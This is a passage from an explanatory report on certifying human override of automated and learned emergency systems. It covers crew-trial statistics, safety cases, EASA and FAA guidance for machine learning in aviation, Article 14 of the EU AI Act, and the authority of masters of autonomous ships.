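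NASA requires Level 1 handling when a crew flies a spacecraft by hand and no failure has degraded the flight controls. It may accept Level 2 after such a failure, or for a task that is difficult in any vehicle. The stricter requirement thus stops applying when a takeover may be most necessary, as on Starliner after its thrusters failed. A separate NASA standard on crew health and human factors partly fills this gap. NASA's overview of that standard lists Level 2 handling "with deficiencies" among the requirements for human-rating.

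If SpaceX and NASA settle their dispute over manual control of the Starship lander, the controls will still need good ratings from pilots. Certifiers should look at the worst rating and the reason for it, not just the average. Ratings of 2, 2 and 8 average 4, which looks like a minor problem even though one of the three pilots could not do the task properly.

Even a good rating doesn't show that a crew will take over successfully in an emergency. The test pilot starts fresh and knows the task is coming, while an astronaut may have to take over without warning after months of weightlessness.

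### How many emergencies crews must get right

In the leak example, crews do better than a system nobody can cancel only if the share of necessary aborts they wrongly cancel (*m*) is less than about 5% of the share of needless aborts they cancel (*c*). If crews cancel 90% of needless aborts, they can wrongly cancel at most about 4.5% of necessary ones.

Suppose the true rate of wrong cancellations is exactly at that limit, which is 4.54% before rounding. The chance that crews get through *n* independent simulated leaks without one is:

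(1 − 0.0454)ⁿ

For 95% confidence that the true rate is below the limit, this chance must be no more than 5%:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9546 ≈ 64.5

Crews therefore have to face 65 real leaks without wrongly cancelling a single abort. The number rises quickly if the limit is stricter:

| Situation | Limit on *m* | Leaks without an error |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alarm, *c* = 0.9 | 4.5% | 65 |
| One sensor alarm, *c* = 0.5 | 2.5% | 118 |
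| Two independent sensors agree, *c* = 0.9 | 0.023% | About 13,000 |

Testing cannot cover the case in the last row, so designers should either prevent the crew from cancelling in that case or require it to produce new evidence first.

A crew that wrongly cancels 2% of necessary aborts should be allowed to cancel, but it also has only a 27% chance of passing a test with 65 leaks. To allow one mistake at the same confidence, the test's designers need 103 leaks. With about 315 leaks and up to eight mistakes allowed, such a crew would pass about four times in five. The designers have to choose the number of leaks and permitted mistakes in advance, because if they keep adding trials until the result looks good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

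The 65 results also have to be independent. If 13 crews each face five leaks, a crew that misunderstands the alarm may make the same mistake five times. With a correlation of 0.2 between results from the same crew, the 65 trials provide only as much information as about 36 independent ones. Using 65 different crews avoids this problem, but NASA doesn't have that many astronauts. Volunteers with similar training could take part, but someone would have to show that they behave like astronauts.

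The mix of real and false alarms in the simulator also affects the result. In the example, only about one alarm in six is real. If most simulator alarms are real, crews will learn to trust them and will wrongly cancel fewer aborts than they would in flight. A realistic mix with 65 real leaks needs about 393 alarms, 328 of them false. The false alarms also test whether crews cancel 90% of needless aborts.

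### Rare events and changing software

Real flights are unlikely to provide this evidence. In the example, the protocol responds to a real leak on about one burn in 1,000, so collecting 65 cases would take nearly 66,000 burns.

Most of the evidence therefore has to come from simulations and staged trials. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that staged trials cover only the situations that engineers have the time and imagination to stage.

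Software updates, even improvements, can also invalidate evidence gathered on the previous version. Suppose engineers adopt the looser limits from the earlier example, which halve the leak sensor's false alarms but miss more leaks. An alarm is now more likely to be real, so a wrong cancellation is a bigger danger. The limit on *m* falls from 4.5% to 2.4%, and crews must handle 126 leaks without an error instead of 65. The old trials no longer justify letting the crew cancel, even though the cancel control is unchanged.

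How much engineers have to retest depends on the kind of system:

- With scripted rules, they can see which lines have changed and work out what those lines affect.
- Retraining a learned model can change its response to any input, including ones that have nothing to do with the reason for retraining.
- A language-model agent may change when its supplier updates the model, even if the spacecraft's engineers change nothing. They should freeze the version they tested.

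Engineers can rerun fault-injection tests automatically on every version, but they can't repeat crew trials each time. It therefore helps to keep what the crew sees and does the same between updates. If the alarm's meaning, reliability and countdown haven't changed, the earlier crew trials are still useful.

### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks a broad claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. The claim that a crew should be able to cancel a leak abort might depend on five others:

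| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The protocol responds to leaks and seldom acts otherwise | Fault injection |
| The cancel button works until the last safe moment | Fault injection and ground tests |
| Crews meet the limit on *m*/*c* | Simulator trials |
| The spacecraft is safe after a cancellation | Hazard analysis and flight trials |
| Someone will notice if any of this changes | Monitoring in service |

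Laying out the argument makes it easier to find assumptions that the separate tests missed. Suppose the crews in the simulator spotted false alarms by checking a second pressure sensor. If both sensors on the actual spacecraft send data through the same unit, one fault in that unit can set off a false alarm and corrupt the second sensor's reading. The protocol and the crews could each pass their tests and still fail together in flight.

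NASA requires programmes to meet numerical safety targets, such as a maximum probability of losing the crew. But it treats the calculation as only part of the case, because the result depends on uncertain assumptions. A programme must also consider its main risks, the measures that control them, and how well the crew's means of survival would work in the time available. If the case succeeds, NASA's Administrator certifies the spacecraft before its first crewed flight. The certificate covers only defined missions within set limits, so evidence for a flight to the Moon doesn't automatically justify one to Mars.

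A safety case can also mislead, because the people who write it usually want approval and can easily collect evidence for a claim without looking hard for evidence against it. Someone independent should therefore try to find flaws in the argument, for example by looking for a plausible fault that would make most crews cancel a necessary abort.

### Certifying machine learning in aircraft

Developers of aircraft software normally show that every piece of code meets a written requirement. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) explains that this doesn't work for a learned model, because its behaviour comes from data.

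EASA says developers must define the conditions in which the system will operate. They should also show that the training data represent those conditions, that the model works on cases it hasn't seen, and that small disturbances don't disrupt it. EASA asks for more evidence where a mistake would do more harm or where people rely more heavily on the AI. An AI tool used in development may not need its own approval if someone independently checks all its output.

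EASA also says that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and tells regulators to ask whether the person's role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal conditions. Regulators could judge this much better from a simulator trial that measures *m* and *c* than from a description of the controls.

EASA divides AI into levels by the role people play. At Level 1 it assists them, at Level 2 it acts under their oversight, and at Level 3 it acts with little or no real-time human intervention. A learned protocol that the crew has time to cancel would fit Level 2, while one that acts too quickly for anyone to intervene would be closer to Level 3.

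According to EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the specifications EASA proposed in November 2025 build on guidance for Levels 1 and 2. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that they leave room for "controlled experimentation" with AI in lower-risk areas. The third issue of EASA's concept paper also covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

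An international working group run by the aerospace standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE is preparing a more detailed standard for developing machine-learning systems. Its first report, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), examined whether existing standards suited machine learning and set out what a new one would need. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026, with supporting material and a study of reinforcement learning due in mid-2027.

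In the United States, the FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. It separates models that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning afterwards. The distinction is useful because a model that changes during a flight is no longer the one engineers tested.

| Document | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, second issue | Published in March 2024 as guidance |
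| EASA concept paper, third issue | Proposed in June 2026; comments closed in August |
| EASA specifications on AI trustworthiness | Proposed in November 2025; not binding |
| EASA rules for particular areas of aviation | Planned for 2026; absent from EASA's September list of its AI work |
| SAE/EUROCAE standard (ED-324/ARP6983) | Draft |
| FAA roadmap | Published in 2024; a plan, not a set of requirements |

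A manufacturer that wants to certify a learned emergency protocol today would therefore have to agree with the regulator, case by case, on much of the evidence. The first approvals are likely to be for less demanding uses. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, names systems that warn of a runway overrun, followed by systems that detect other aircraft. A pilot can ignore a wrong warning more easily than a wrong movement of the controls.

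### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to make effective human oversight possible. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar so that it halts in a safe state. The system must also help them understand its limits and stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much.

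Article 14 requires controls and information but sets no limit on wrong cancellations, so a system could comply even if its operators did more harm than good by overriding it. The stop button suits some machines better than others. A conveyor belt is usually safe when it stops, but an aircraft in flight has to keep flying, so its safe state has to be something like level flight under the pilot's control.

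Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. There are now two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for AI in certain listed uses, including safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity
- 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in certain regulated products, such as pressure equipment

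Developers who put a type of system on the market before the relevant date can generally keep selling it without complying until they significantly change its design. A plant could therefore install a learned shutdown system in 2027 and run it for years even if the system does not meet Article 14.

The regulation also narrows the definition of a safety component to systems whose provider intends them to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A learned detector that starts an emergency shutdown clearly qualifies, but a language-model assistant that only explains the alarm might not, because the regulation excludes systems meant solely to assist users. This exclusion is a weakness because a misleading explanation, like a broken gauge, can lead an operator to cancel a shutdown that was needed.

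Like the Act's logging duties, Article 14 will affect aircraft, cars, trains and marine equipment mainly through their existing safety laws. A July 2026 EU regulation moved machinery, including industrial robots, into the same group. The European Commission must write the AI requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The same regulation also lets EU countries permit real-world tests of high-risk AI in all these products.

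With this approach, an aircraft manufacturer does not have to satisfy two regulators with different ideas about overrides, but each industry may get a different version of Article 14 at a different time.

The Act excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, largely because the EU's treaties leave national security to its member countries. An air force that wanted a machine-learning version of Auto GCAS would follow its own country's military rules.

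### The master of an autonomous ship

The master, the person in command of a ship, traditionally has final authority at sea. SOLAS, the main treaty on maritime safety, forbids anyone, including the owner, to stop the master from taking a decision that the master judges necessary for safety.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has a working group on autonomous ships, which agreed in 2023 that every such ship should have a human master, however automated it is. The master need not always be on board, but should have the means to intervene when necessary. The IMO planned to adopt a voluntary code for these ships in May 2026 and to bring a mandatory one into force in January 2032.

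NASA gives the right to override to the crew on board, while the IMO's principle gives it to the master, who may be in an office on land. Distance is a smaller problem for ships than for spacecraft, because a satellite link adds only about a second of delay and a large ship often takes minutes to turn or stop. Losing the link is more serious, because a master on land can then no longer override anything. The ship then needs an emergency protocol that works without the master, and designers have to test what happens if the link fails halfway through an override.

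A master on land also doesn't share the danger and, by the argument from consent, can't accept it on behalf of passengers or people on other ships. The master should therefore need stronger evidence before cancelling, even though they may have more time and a calmer place to judge it.
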